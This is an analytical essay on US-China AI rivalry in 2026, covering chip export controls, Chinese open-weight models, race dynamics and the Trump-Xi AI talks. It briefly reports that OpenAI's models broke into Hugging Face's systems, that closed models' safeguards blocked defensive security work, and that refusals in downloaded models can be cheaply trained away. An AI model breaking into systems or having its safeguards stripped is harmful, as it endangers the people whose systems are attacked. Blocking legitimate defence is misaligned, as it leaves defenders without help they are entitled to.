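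Providers could also put harmless, distinctive quirks into the answers they send to suspected copiers, then look for those quirks in the next open-weight model. Outsiders could check the result, since anyone can download the model. To find out how much the copied answers had helped, researchers could train two copies of a small model, one with the answers and one without, but they could hardly afford to do this with a model of Kimi K3's size.

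So far there has been little coordination whose effects could be tested. According to Meserole, Forum members had not even discussed joint countermeasures by June. Any change since then in how far China lags would mostly be due to chip rules, the developers' own work and defences that companies adopted separately.

### Huawei's chips and China's open models

A rival under pressure may change direction instead of slowing down. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. The market research firm IDC later estimated that Huawei had shipped about 812,000 AI accelerators in China in 2025, and that Chinese suppliers together had about 41 percent of the market. The two figures for Huawei may not be comparable, because it could have used parts stockpiled in earlier years. Shipment counts also don't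 reflect differences in chip performance, but Chinese customers were clearly getting a lot of domestic chips.

On 20 November 2026 Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200 chip. He said the Chinese were trying to build their own range of chips but were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The lack of orders is a poor measure of demand, because Beijing was rationing H200s so that customers would buy Chinese chips.

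Beijing's attitude to the controls is hard to judge. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) suggested in May that China had become less anxious for relief as it pursued self-sufficiency. But Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that loosening the controls was one of Xi's main requests in Washington in September. China could reasonably want both self-sufficiency and looser controls, since it needs Nvidia's chips until Huawei's are good enough. Trump himself acknowledged the risk of withholding chips, saying that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

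China was pursuing chip independence long before the United States restricted AI chip exports in 2022, but the restrictions have probably given the effort more money and more willing customers. Whether they were a mistake depends on how long Huawei takes to catch up. If it takes ten years, the controls will have held China back considerably during the years that matter most to people who expect rapid progress in AI. If it takes three, the United States will have given up sales and influence for a brief delay.

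Chinese models are also finding users. Global Times reported that they held the top four places on the OpenRouter marketplace by tokens processed in the 30 days to 18 November, with DeepSeek first. Fedasiuk makes the broader claim that Chinese open models account for most of the world's AI workloads. OpenRouter's rankings can't establish that, because they leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and companies that run models on their own machines.

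A large share of tokens can also bring in a small share of revenue. Suppose Chinese models process 60 percent of a marketplace's tokens at 50 cents per million, and American models process the rest at $10 per million. The American models would earn about 93 percent of the revenue. Chinese developers may therefore have many users but little income to spend on their next model.

Pressure may not have caused Kimi's popularity, because a cheap, downloadable model would attract users anyway. But that popularity limits what pressure can achieve. Even if American companies withhold Claude from Moonshot, Moonshot can still build a worldwide following by giving Kimi away.

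### What a lead could buy

The main safety argument for pressure is that a developer with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. Dario Amodei made this argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He supported chip controls mainly because he wanted democracies to stay ahead, but added that they could use part of their lead to learn how their models work internally before building much more powerful ones.

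Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a similar result with a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Teams race to build a powerful AI, and each precaution slows a team down. A team that knows it is far ahead can take many precautions and still win, but teams that are close together have a reason to skip them. If each month of extra testing reduces a developer's lead by a month, a developer that is six months ahead can test for five extra months and still finish first, while one that is two weeks ahead must keep its extra testing under two weeks.

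Extra time is also useful after a model is finished. Anthropic's partners, for example, used early access to Mythos to improve their defences. Once an open-weight model has similar hacking abilities, attackers can download it and, as Just Security points out, cheaply train away its refusals. A hospital's software supplier therefore has only the time between the two models to find and fix faults in its software. Extending that gap from five months to seven would help even if no developer slowed its research.

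This seems to be the best argument for coordinated pressure, because it doesn't require the companies to agree to a pause or China to stop. But it holds only if defenders have access to the model. A restricted release that kept a model from most hospitals as well as from Moonshot would waste much of the time it gained.

It is much less certain that the United States would use its lead to slow research. Even if China were two years behind, OpenAI would still worry about Anthropic and Google. In September, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop its progress because America was ahead. By that reasoning, a larger lead would not be a reason to slow down.

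Supporters can reply that companies can slow down without waiting for the president. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would again. A developer will find it easier to persuade its investors to accept a slowdown if no rival is only a month behind. That is a good reason to value a lead, but a lead only makes caution easier. Companies would also need to commit to using it that way, preferably through commitments that outsiders could check.

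### Racing, trust and concentrated power

The race model treats the rival's speed as fixed, but a rival may respond to pressure by trying harder. Chinese officials who believe that Washington wants to keep them permanently behind have reason to spend more and tolerate more risk. American officials would then see China accelerating and press harder. Advocates of pressure answer that China would race anyway, because AI offers the prospect of wealth and military power. They are probably right about the ambition, though events could still change how urgently Beijing pursues it. Nobody can observe how fast China would have moved without the controls.

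Pressure may also weaken the trust that agreements need. Roytburg reports that Pakistan warned at the Security Council against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology. Pakistan was not neutral, since it had helped found China's rival AI organisation, but other countries could share its worry. Suppose American experts tell Chinese experts that a type of model is too dangerous to release. If the American government is also trying to hold back Chinese AI, Chinese developers may reasonably wonder whether the advice is really about safety.

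Rivals can make agreements without trusting each other if they can check compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear arms in 1972 while the West was still restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc. Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries begin with something all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then develop ways to verify one another's commitments. Pressure can help a negotiator, who may offer to relax it, but only if the other side believes that better conduct would bring relief. China would have no reason to believe this if the controls were designed to keep it behind permanently.

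The objection about power concerns what happens inside the countries applying the pressure. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, told the Security Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. His example was an incident in the summer, when OpenAI's models broke into his company's systems. His team tried to use closed American models for defence, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead.

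Anthropic and OpenAI both sell closed models, and Roytburg notes that the extensive testing requirements they favour would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet. Joint restrictions on access would add to that advantage. The government also gains power, because companies that depend on its approval find it harder to refuse other demands. On 20 November Trump announced that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and would penalise those that tried, according to KJZZ. He gave few details, so it is unclear what law he would use.

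The best argument for concentrating power in a few AI companies is that they can be held to account. A court can order Anthropic to stop selling a model, but nobody can recall a model that has been downloaded millions of times. This argument is persuasive for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but much less so for one that sorts customer complaints. It also assumes that courts and legislatures will control these companies, which becomes harder as the government comes to rely on them. Agreements on who may have a new model, or which models a business may use, raise all of these problems, while sharing technical evidence of fraud raises few of them.

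Companies subject to both American and Chinese rules bear some of the cost. On 30 November, American agencies warned that companies that complied with American sanctions or export controls could have their assets seized under new Chinese rules, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards.

### Negotiating with the rival

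The year's meetings between Trump and Xi offer a partial test of whether pressure and negotiation can proceed together. Before their May summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that AI belonged on the agenda because a dangerous model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can do harm anywhere. On 19 May, China announced that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The United States did not immediately make a similar announcement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

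The first session took place in September, about two weeks after American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. After Xi visited Washington that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. It said the next exchange would take place by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

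On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. This could be valuable, but it is in tension with Trump's remark in September that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". The two positions are compatible if officials share methods for finding dangers without revealing how to build the model, but a good test for hacking ability may also help someone train a model to hack.

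The United States then announced its rule on overseas data centres, days before the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead. The rule took effect on 19 November. The presidents still met that day for about an hour, and both sounded cheerful, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

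| Subject | What officials announced by 20 November | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments agreed to set one up | Which incidents count and how the channel would work |
| AI safety | Xi called for closer coordination and human control | Any specific duty |
| Military AI | Bessent said both presidents wanted people involved in every major operation | What counts as major, and how anyone would check |
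| "Joint guardrails" | Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to create some | Their content and timing |
| Wider relations | China said the two sides would draw up an action plan | Details and a timetable |

The public account of the military understanding, which sounds like the most important result, comes from Bessent. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's statement on the meeting mentions human control of AI but no particular limit on military systems. The idea also had a precedent in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more operations, but a commander could claim to be involved by approving either a whole campaign or each strike.

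Trump's guardrails were a bigger surprise. In September he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", but eight weeks later he said the technology "may be too super". If he meant it, the talks changed his view more than the public results suggest.

Pressure did not stop the American and Chinese governments from talking. But talking was fairly easy, because none of the announced commitments would demand much of either country or require it to reveal anything. Washington had also limited the pressure, threatening sanctions on Moonshot without imposing them. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes how Washington had let Nvidia sell the H200, while China suspended some controls on rare earths, the metals needed for many electronic products. Governments applied most of the pressure that coincided with the talks, so we can infer even less from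 the meetings about how Beijing would react to a joint refusal by American companies.

Some analysts think China gained more from the arrangement. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs a research institute on China at a Taiwanese university, said Beijing's aim was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). If so, talks can continue alongside pressure because neither side expects them to change much. A better measure of success, proposed by Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, is whether the governments can turn their presidents' promises into working arrangements. An incident channel with named staff and a list of reportable events would be one such arrangement.

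The presidents planned to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than a month before their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.
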